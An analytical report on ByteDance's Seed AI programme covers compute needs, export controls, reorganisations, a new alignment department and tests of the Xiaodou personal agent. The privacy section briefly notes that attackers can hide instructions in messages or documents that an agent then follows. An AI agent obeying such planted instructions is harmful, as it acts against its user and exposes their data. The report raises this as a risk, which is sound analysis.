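| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Chips for 50 trillion tokens | Chips for 200 trillion tokens |
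|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 240,000 | 980,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 431 | 84,000 | 340,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 37,000 | 150,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 16,000 | 64,000 |

Training in lower precision, which Zhu says Seed is working on, could cut these numbers by up to half on chips that support it.

The model looks affordable for ByteDance. If an H200 costs $50,000, including its share of the servers, network and building, the chips for the run cost about $2 billion to $7.5 billion, and ByteDance can reuse them. The company is more likely to struggle to get that many good chips into one cluster and keep them free for training.

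Serving users takes computing power that ByteDance also needs for training. Its models were handling 180 trillion tokens a day in June. If each token used 10 billion active parameters on average, four months of that service would take about 4 × 10^26 operations, as much as a training run in the middle of the estimates above. The true figure could be much lower, since models can store and reuse the results for text they have already read. People close to Volcano Engine told 陈 and 高 that Seedance and the image model Seedream account for more than half of the tokens, so the language models also have to share chips with ByteDance's most successful AI products. ByteDance needs still more computing power to generate synthetic data and for the virtual-world model that Zhang Yiming oversees.

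### What up to $70 billion would buy

ByteDance has discussed spending up to $70 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *张一鸣最新定调*, the November commentary on Zhang's remarks. The Star cited a September Bloomberg report that the company had secured a $30 billion loan as it rushed to acquire data centres and other hardware.

ByteDance has good reason to borrow, because $70 billion is well over a year's profit at its current rate. A September headline on the financial news site 华尔街见闻 put its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $120 billion, close to Meta's, and its profit at $20 billion, down because of AI spending. AI doesn't yet bring in much by comparison. 陈 and 高 report that Volcano Engine, which has about half the Chinese market for selling access to models, aims for more than 40 billion yuan (about $5.6 billion) in revenue this year, up from around 15 billion.

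The biggest American companies plan to spend two to three times as much as ByteDance. In October, Fortune put 2026 capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Meta is the closest comparison because it also relies on advertising and builds models mainly for its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, so no single American budget is directly comparable to ByteDance's. The American figures also include warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, which makes the gap look somewhat bigger than it is.

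Export controls widen the gap again by limiting which chips ByteDance can buy. American rules restrict sales to China mainly by how much arithmetic a chip can do. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limit, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. The H20 is poor for training, which consists mostly of arithmetic, but it works well for generating answers to users, because the chip then spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory.

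In December 2025 the American government said it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. If ByteDance can get enough of these, the export controls would leave it one generation of chips behind American labs using Blackwell. It would need more than twice as many chips as they do, along with more electricity and networking. If it has to train on H20s, it would need about fifteen times as many, which is hardly practical. ByteDance has reportedly ordered export-compliant Nvidia cards, but its total spending doesn't show how many of them are suitable for training.

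ByteDance can partly avoid the controls by using data centres abroad, because the restrictions apply mainly to chips shipped to China. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. The American government could stop tolerating this, so it is an uncertain basis for a plan that runs to 2029 or 2030.

### Chinese chips

Chinese chips would remove that dependence. In the scholarship speech that 王 reproduced, Zhu said ByteDance had pretrained the Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips and would use the experience for larger training runs on the next generation of those chips.

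That is a real achievement, but it is small compared with the current plan. The South China Morning Post called Seed-OSS's 36 billion parameters a modest size, when other Chinese companies were releasing open models dozens of times larger. By the formula above, its pretraining took about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The very large model would take 58 times as many operations on the lower of the two main estimates and 230 times as many on the higher one. A bigger cluster also breaks down more often. If each chip fails once in five years, a cluster of 1,000 chips has a failure about every two days, and a cluster of 84,000 has nearly two an hour.

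Yicai's article gives some grounds for optimism. DeepSeek's 98.5% shows that programmers can run the Ascend 950 at nearly full speed, at least for one operation used in running models. Analysts at CITIC Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expect Chinese chips to meet the needs of more large-model training and inference in 2027, though they say the chips still perform worse than advanced foreign hardware. Training a whole model is harder than running one operation at full speed, because the chips must constantly exchange results. ByteDance could plausibly train a frontier-size model on Chinese chips by 2028, but Seed-OSS is rather weak evidence for this.

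### Whether efficiency can make up for hardware

Zhu argued in the speech that a company short of resources can reach the top only if it gets significantly more from each unit of computing. ByteDance has published good work on this, especially on its training system MegaScale and Hyper-Connections, the model design that DeepSeek later adapted.

MegaScale, a 2024 paper by ByteDance researchers, describes ways to reduce the time chips spend waiting when thousands of them train one model. Chips wait for results from other chips, for data, or for someone to replace a broken machine. Engineers measure the waste by *model FLOPs utilisation*, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. The researchers sent data between chips while the chips were still calculating, and built tools that find faulty machines and restart the run automatically. They reached 55.2% utilisation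 when training a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 Nvidia chips. Training was 1.34 times as fast as with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training software.

A later version, MegaScale-MoE, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 352 billion parameters on 1,440 chips, 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM. Such gains are limited, because a system that already uses 55% of its chips' speed would be only about 1.8 times as fast if it wasted nothing.

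Hyper-Connections replaces the single stream of information between a model's layers with several (four in the main experiment). The model learns how to mix these streams before and after each layer. The layers stay the same size, so the method adds little computation.

Zhu's figure of 1.8 times faster convergence comes from a model with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, trained on 500 billion tokens. The version with four streams needed a little over half as many tokens as the baseline to reach the same loss. In a follow-up paper, DeepSeek found that the original design became unstable in a model with 27 billion parameters, because repeated mixing of the streams could amplify the signals enormously. DeepSeek fixed this by restricting how the streams mix. The gain of 1.8 times may therefore not hold at 10 trillion parameters.

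If ByteDance keeps both gains in full, which is a generous assumption, its training becomes about 2.4 times as efficient. That would cancel the difference between an Ascend 950 and an H200, but less than half the difference between an Ascend and a Blackwell chip, and only if the rival using those chips has made no comparable improvements. ByteDance published both methods, so the American labs can use them, and those labs presumably have others they keep to themselves. Efficiency can stop a chip shortage from becoming fatal, but it probably won't give Seed the faster progress it needs to catch up.

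### Staff and departures

Seed has between 1,000 and 2,000 people, depending on the report. Moonshot, a far smaller company, built Kimi K3, so a shortage of researchers is unlikely to be holding Seed back.

Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance from Google DeepMind in February 2025 to run research on foundation models, and became head of Seed that October, according to 25号观察, a commentary account on the business site Huxiu. Zhu, the previous head of Seed, then reported to him. Seed 2.0 was the first important model under Wu.

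Several researchers have left ByteDance. 凤凰网科技 reported on 2 November that Huang Wenhao, who ran model evaluation, had left and might start a company. Huang had earlier led the training of Yi-34B, a well-regarded open model, at the start-up 01.AI. Others had left the language and vision teams over the previous year, and some had already raised money for their own companies. ByteDance has tried to keep staff by increasing the value of their stock options, and it reportedly gives Seed staff separate equity. It is also spending heavily on new recruits, according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, published on 1 December.

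At least one reported departure is uncertain. On 19 November 字母AI reported that Zhou Chang, a senior researcher on multimodal models, had left. Less than three weeks later, in a letter to staff, Liang Rubo gave new duties to Shi Guang, which 25号观察 says is Zhou's name inside the company. If that is right, the report was wrong or at least premature.

Losing an evaluation head could matter more than it appears to, because Seed needs evaluation to tell whether its pretraining is improving. It has ruled out distillation partly to keep that progress measurable. The harm may be limited because, according to 凤凰网科技, Seed was already spreading evaluation work across several engineering teams.

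### The reorganisations of 2026

Seed used to divide much of its work by type of material, with separate teams for text, code, images and speech. In August it formed four departments based on stages of training instead, as TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reported. Tech商业 names their heads:

- Pretrain Data, under Li Chenggang, prepares data of all kinds.
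- Horizon RL, under Tang Shengyu, uses reinforcement learning to raise the models' basic abilities.
- Product Posttrain-Work, under Qin Yujia, turns models into agents, mainly for business customers.
- Product Posttrain-Chat, under Zhu, prepares the conversational models for consumers.

The new structure suits a company that wants to train one huge model, which needs a single supply of data rather than four. The structure also makes it easier to see which stage went wrong.

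Liang took over as head of Seed with a letter to staff on 8 December 2026. Nine people there now report to him, including Wu, Xiang, Zhu and the heads of the other three August departments. 财新网's *字节跳动调整组织架构 CEO梁汝波直接负责大模型部门* (2026) described the wider changes as a major reorganisation, five years after ByteDance divided itself into six business units.

Liang's stated reasons concern the whole company. He wrote that ByteDance had made compromises in its organisation as it expanded, and that it should return to arranging people by function, with shared technology across its products. He cited Apple and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as examples. His new version of the company's mission begins with "exchanging computation for intelligence". In the text that 大厂日爆 and Huxiu published, he does not criticise Wu or Seed's models, or give a date for catching up with anyone.

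The explanations for the change at Seed come from outside the company. 25号观察 guessed that Wu's demotion was "probably" related to Seed's poor year. The Information linked the move to ByteDance's attempt to catch up with Moonshot and DeepSeek. Both inferences are reasonable, because the return to functional departments didn't require a new head of Seed, and Liang had told employees in August that the language models were falling further behind. But Wu has kept a senior job, and Liang may simply have wanted direct control of the company's most expensive project.

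Liang is now responsible for the very large model as well as Doubao and Seedance, so he can settle disputes among them over chips. However, he also has to run a company with about $240 billion in annual revenue, and Seed has had three heads in two years. Researchers are being asked to be patient until at least 2029, and the plan would benefit from managers who stay that long.

### The safety and alignment department

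In October 2026 Seed set up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The Paper learned of it from an internal email, according to DoNews. Alignment means making models follow people's intentions and safety limits. Preparedness means getting ready for the dangers of stronger models, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The department's head, Yan Lin, reported to Wu. Seed moved its Responsible AI team and some of its Chat staff into the department, which has about ten core researchers.

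It is separate from the training-data department that ByteDance formed in August, which is run by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) includes "safety" in that department's name too.

Yan's department is to write rules for how models should behave, test them for dangerous abilities, train them to be safer, and build protections and monitoring for models in use. Other Chinese labs have mostly left this work to company-wide compliance teams, according to The Paper. Seed also plans to work openly with outside researchers and testers.

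It is unknown whether the department can stop a release. On the day of the announcement, 华尔街见闻 noted that ByteDance had not disclosed whether the new team would take part in release reviews, or could demand further tests or suspend a feature. It contrasted this with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards once models reach set capability levels. Coverage of the department up to early December mentions no such thresholds from Seed and no published safety evaluations by Yan's team.

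Ten researchers are about 1% of Seed's staff, by the lower count. That is very few to test a model the size of Mythos 5 that can also act on users' behalf, though it might be enough for a chatbot. Their place in the organisation is also less clear now, because Yan is not among the nine people Liang listed as reporting to him.

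## The Spell personal agent and its place in the plan

ByteDance had been working on a personal agent, code-named Spell, for months before Zhang Yiming reportedly told staff about one. The project grew out of an assistant for a single model of phone. On 24 November 2026 ByteDance opened a test of an agent called Xiaodou ("little bean"), which is very probably Spell under its public name. The agent could help ByteDance reach the frontier by earning money or producing training data, but there is little evidence of either so far.

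### From the phone assistant to Xiaodou

ByteDance previewed the Doubao phone assistant in December 2025 on an engineering prototype from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. The assistant could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen and simulating taps. Within days, banks, WeChat, Alipay and the delivery service Meituan began to restrict it, according to 虎嗅网's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026). ByteDance replied that the phone was a preview for developers and switched off the assistant's control of those apps.

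A consumer version followed on ZTE's Nubia NaviX Ultra on 14 September 2026. It answers questions about what is on the screen and searches the user's photos, messages and notes, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) gives ByteDance's example of a user asking for a car to the office. The assistant confirms the usual address, picks a type of car and places the order. Control by simulated taps, which had caused the trouble in December, was still in beta.

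The phone assistant's team also led Spell. Wu (2026), in *ByteDance’s Doubao reportedly preparing personal AI agent, codenamed Spell*, dates Spell's first small internal tests to April and says ByteDance kept the project quiet partly because of the phone's schedule. ByteDance sped up after Meta launched Muse on 8 September. 大厂日爆 reported that the whole Doubao product line spent the Mid-Autumn holiday rebuilding a product to match Muse, with a trial version due by 30 September. ByteDance insiders told Caixin about a similar push before the October holiday, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节、腾讯加速个人AI智能体研发，追赶Meta Muse* (2026). By then, the Spell team and Doubao's conversation team were working on the product together.

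The link between Spell and Xiaodou comes from press reports. A TechNode item of 30 September gave Xiaodou as the tentative name of an app in internal testing, and cited earlier reports that the project had been known as Spell. ByteDance's description at the launch, as relayed in 紫牛新闻's *豆包个人AI助理产品“小豆”开启邀请制公测* (2026), calls Xiaodou an "exploratory" product and doesn't mention Spell. The timing and the planned form, a separate app tied to Doubao, are consistent with Xiaodou being Spell. But if ByteDance did rebuild the product in September, Xiaodou may contain little of what the company was testing in April.

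### What Xiaodou does

Xiaodou is currently a separate app for iPhones and Android phones, although Caixin's subheading incorrectly placed it inside the main Doubao app. ByteDance plans to move Xiaodou's functions into Doubao gradually, but TechNode noted that the company gave no timetable. Users need an invitation code, and each new user gets one to pass on. People were soon reselling the codes, according to 科技狐's *全网一码难求，豆包小豆究竟咋回事* (2026).

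The app has four tabs: a chat, a page of recommendations, a list of tasks in progress, and a page showing what Xiaodou has stored about the user. Xiaodou already has information about new users who log in with a Doubao account. In 爱范儿's *实测小豆* (2026), the tester found a summary of past work and interests drawn from old Doubao conversations. Parts of it were wrong, but users can fix errors by typing the correct information.

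Most of Xiaodou's usefulness depends on which apps and data the user connects to it. The tester's version could read contacts, call records, the calendar, text messages, location, Douyin and files on Baidu's cloud storage. It also works with health data and with Feishu, ByteDance's office software. Plug-ins cover taxis, trains, flights, Notion, GitHub and competing office products from Tencent and Alibaba.

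Neither ByteDance's launch description nor the early reviews name the model behind all this. Doubao runs on Seed's models, so Xiaodou probably does too.

A test by 凤凰网科技 on 25 November shows how a task runs from request to result:

1. The tester connected a Feishu account and a Douyin account, which gave Xiaodou permission to read them.
2. The tester asked it to sort recently watched or saved Douyin videos into a Feishu table, and to summarise research notes about personal agents stored in Feishu.
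3. Xiaodou worked in the background while the tester carried on chatting about other things.
4. After ten minutes or so, it returned a table of 24 videos with a dashboard, and a file summarising the research.

Doing this by hand would have meant copying links, titles and viewing statistics from one app to the other. The job is useful but fairly easy for a current model, because every step reads or writes data through a connection that ByteDance controls.

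Xiaodou can also start tasks without being asked. In ByteDance's demonstration video, it has a record of when the user opened a bag of cat food and estimates from daily use how much is left. A 1,500-gram bag lasts 30 days if the cat eats 50 grams a day, so Xiaodou might message the user on day 25. Once the user agrees, it orders more and sets a reminder for the following month.

### Comparison with Muse

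Xiaodou's design is very close to Muse's, according to 凤凰网科技. The comparison below draws on that test, 紫牛新闻 and 财新网.

| | Xiaodou | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 24 November 2026, by invitation | 8 September 2026 |
| Access | Its own app, later also Doubao | Its own app or WhatsApp |
| Personal data | Doubao chats, Douyin, Feishu, texts, calendar, health data | Email and files, among others |
| Memory and background work | Long-term memory, unprompted reminders, continuing tasks | Long-term memory, continuing work towards long-term goals |
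| Phone calls | An AI voice calls certain kinds of business | Meta tested having human staff handle some calls |

Muse and Xiaodou differ mainly in the data they use. Muse can read a user's email, while Xiaodou relies more on data from ByteDance's own products, including what a person watches and buys on Douyin. Muse is also much more widely used. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that it had passed 10 million users, about six weeks after launch.

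### Early tests

Reviewers liked the reminders best. When 科技狐's tester forgot to collect a parcel after working late, Xiaodou found the notice in the tester's text messages and sent a reminder. It also detected from watch data that the tester had slept badly, and offered to set an earlier bedtime.

Xiaodou also checked recent files without being asked as soon as 凤凰网科技's tester connected Feishu, and wrongly warned that a research project still lacked five important pictures. The tester had already finished the project but had never updated the document. Xiaodou had read the file correctly but couldn't tell that it was out of date. It suggested that the tester label finished work and regularly clear out old memories, which left the tester wondering why an assistant should need so much managing.

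Xiaodou's phone calls mostly failed. Across the three reviews, it called four restaurants and got an answer from one, learning in a 54-second call that no booking was necessary. Two of the others hung up and the third said nothing. Xiaodou also refused to call a swimming pool about lessons, because ByteDance allows calls only for certain services.

Four calls are too few to estimate a success rate, but the reasons for the failures are fairly clear. Xiaodou opens by announcing that the call is AI-generated and recorded, and a busy restaurant may mistake it for advertising or fraud. Restaurants also have little reason to cooperate, as 凤凰网科技 pointed out. If one customer's agent calls ten restaurants, nine of them spend time on the call and get no business. Direct connections to booking systems would probably work better than a more persuasive voice.

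### Revenue while the models mature

ByteDance could use the agent to keep users and earn money while Seed is still behind. Its pricing and rollout plans are consistent with this. Xiaodou has a free plan and three paid ones, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month, according to 凤凰网科技, and ByteDance says it will bring the functions to Doubao's much larger audience. But ByteDance hasn't said this money would support Seed until 2029 or 2030, so that part is an inference.

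Subscription revenue would be small for ByteDance. If 1% of Doubao's 419 million monthly users paid for the cheapest plan, they would bring in about 3.4 billion yuan ($480 million) a year. That is 12% of what ByteDance estimated its model business would earn in a year, but less than 1% of the $70 billion it has discussed spending on AI infrastructure. Agents also cost more to run than chatbots because they keep working between conversations, so Xiaodou may not make a profit.

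Keeping users may be worth more than the fees. 爱范儿's *豆包加入个人助理之战* (2026) argues that an agent improves as it learns about its user, which makes switching to another one harder. The essay cites a Stanford workshop report that expects personal background information to become scarcer than basic reasoning ability, and so more valuable. If so, ByteDance could keep its customers for years with a good model that isn't the best. The essay also describes letting users store their memories independently and lend them to any agent, which would shrink this advantage.

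This is the most plausible commercial reason for the agent. However, it would help ByteDance survive being behind rather than catch up, and the company can already afford to be behind because of its advertising business.

### Feedback for training agents

The agent would matter more for the 2029–2030 date if it made Seed's models better. Zhang Chi and Zhu Wenjia both said that the frontier labs learn more from their users than ByteDance does. Each task in Xiaodou leaves a record of the user's request, the model's actions and the user's reaction, which is the kind of record Seed lacks.

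Seed could turn such a record into training material. In the case of the finished research project, the tester's complaint shows that an incomplete document doesn't always mean unfinished work. Engineers could build a practice task with similar files, let a model attempt it many times, and reward the attempts in which it asks whether the project is still active before sending reminders about it. With thousands of such cases, reinforcement learning might teach the model to judge what is current.

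Several things limit how far this would help Seed catch up:

- Most of the tasks are errands. Records of restaurant bookings and cat food won't teach a model to write a large program or do research, where the frontier labs are furthest ahead.
- The results are hard to interpret. If a restaurant hangs up, the model may have done nothing wrong, and if a user ignores a reminder, it may have been useless or just badly timed.
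- Competitors get the same kind of feedback. OpenAI launched its own personal agent, Dots, on 30 September, according to 财新网, and Muse has millions of users. Seed gains on its rivals only if it learns *more* from its users than they do.

ByteDance hasn't said that it will use Xiaodou to train Seed's models. TechNode described the beta as a separate place to test agent features before they reach Doubao. The closest the company has come is Zhang's reported remark, months before Xiaodou's release, about pooling ByteDance's products to gain an advantage in data.

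### A separate consumer contest

Xiaodou may instead have little to do with the race against OpenAI and Anthropic. Other large Chinese internet companies are building similar agents. 凤凰网科技 lists Tencent's Xiaowei inside WeChat, Alibaba's Qwen Go! and Ant Group's Lingguang 2.0, and Tencent is also testing a cloud assistant called LightVela. ByteDance would probably have needed an agent to defend Doubao even if Seed already had the best model.

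The early tests support this view. Xiaodou can watch prices only in Douyin's own shop because it has no connection to other stores. Its analysis of the tester's Douyin account left out view counts because the connection didn't provide them. It also couldn't read data from several of ByteDance's own products, such as the news app Toutiao. A stronger model would not fix these problems. It would help with the outdated document, but even there, only the tester had the missing information.

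This account fits the evidence best so far. Success with Xiaodou would mainly show that ByteDance has good connections and a large audience, much as Doubao's popularity does. The feedback account is the most speculative of the three, and the only one in which the agent could bring parity closer.

### Doubao Work and rival models

Office work would give Seed better feedback than errands. ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an agent for businesses, on 25 August. It can split a goal into steps and call the tools it needs, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Doubao Work with Feishu integration and 30-day free access* (2026). With the user's permission, it can also operate a browser or a whole computer, fill in forms and compare documents. 卜 writes in *加入个人AI Agent大战！豆包被曝将推个人助理产品“Spell”，4月已内测* that long tasks can continue on a cloud computer after the user turns off their own machine.

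Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* describes the launch as part of a wider shift towards office products, after Chinese internet companies had spent billions of yuan to win consumers. According to a Caixin headline of 18 November, Doubao's office product had more than 8 million daily users and Tencent's WorkBuddy had over 10 million.

Since the launch, ByteDance has added a function to Doubao Work that lets users record their screen while they do a job and turns the recording into a reusable skill. These recordings show people working step by step, which short videos don't. ByteDance hasn't said whether it trains Seed on them, and business customers might well object if it did.

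钛媒体 reported that the product also offers a competitor's model, Moonshot's Kimi 3.1 Pro. This makes good commercial sense because customers who prefer Kimi can stay with ByteDance while Seed improves, but it weakens the feedback Seed gets. When a user picks Kimi, the record contains Kimi's answers and actions, and ByteDance's ban on distillation stops Seed from training on them. ByteDance could still learn about Seed's weaknesses from the request itself and from which tasks make people leave Seed's model, but Seed probably gets the least practice on the hardest tasks.

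### Other companies' apps

ByteDance's agents can reach other companies' apps in two ways. The phone assistant taps on the screen as a person would, while Xiaodou, according to the reviews, uses account connections and plug-ins. Connections are more reliable and less controversial, but an agent can get only what the other company chooses to share through them.

The tapping relies on an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program built into the system send taps to any app. ByteDance introduced a protocol called SAEP with the consumer phone, which lets developers object to the assistant operating their apps. *阿宝、小微和豆包* (张, 2026) lists seven options, including a complete ban, a ban on screenshots and limits on posting. For the first 30 days, the assistant was to operate only system apps, ByteDance's own apps and those whose developers had agreed. ByteDance would then gradually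 add apps whose developers hadn't refused, in an order based on risk.

SAEP's weak point is that it treats silence as consent. 张 doubts this would hold up legally, and 虎嗅网 compares it to entering a house because the owner didn't lock the door. 虎嗅网 also points out that ByteDance's cloud arm helped write an industry standard that forbids agents from operating financial apps without the institution's permission. WeChat's own agent, unlike SAEP, requires the developer's agreement first.

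Other lawyers are more favourable to ByteDance. *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports on a seminar at Fudan University where most speakers thought an agent is the user's tool, so an app shouldn't be able to demand its own consent except for payments and other sensitive matters. They also cited an American case in which an appeals court lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose AI browser shops on users' behalf. None of this binds a Chinese court, and large platforms can block an agent technically regardless of the law. For an agent that has to work across many apps, this resistance may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of Seed's models.

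### Privacy and mistakes

Xiaodou needs far more personal data than a chatbot does. Someone who connects everything gives it their messages, movements, sleep, work documents and viewing habits in one place. 科技狐 considers this a fair exchange if users understand it and stay in control. But text messages and company files also contain information about other people, who haven't agreed to share it. An employee who connects a company Feishu account may expose colleagues' work.

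Reading strangers' messages also creates a security risk. Attackers can hide instructions in a message or document, hoping that an agent will follow them as if they came from its user. AI agents are known to be vulnerable to this, and the reviews didn't test how well Xiaodou resists such attacks.

Mistakes become more serious when the agent acts instead of giving advice. In one of ByteDance's demonstrations, the user tells Xiaodou to send out the final version of some material by four o'clock, and it does so on time. But in 凤凰网科技's test, it mistook an old document for a current one. If it made that mistake when sending a file to a client, the user would find out afterwards. One lawyer at the Fudan seminar proposed letting agents handle low-risk errands alone but requiring the user to confirm anything that involves money or identity. Xiaodou meets that standard when it asks for approval before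 buying cat food, but outgoing documents deserve the same check.

ByteDance says Xiaodou acts within the user's instructions and permissions, and that users can change or pause its tasks. It also says Xiaodou identifies itself as an AI on calls, keeps a recording and transcript, and doesn't call private or foreign numbers. These safeguards are sensible for a test with few users. The launch description doesn't cover how long ByteDance keeps the connected data, whether Seed may train on it, who is responsible for a mistaken purchase, or any review by Seed's new safety department. ByteDance will need to settle these questions before it gives the same abilities to everyone who uses Doubao.
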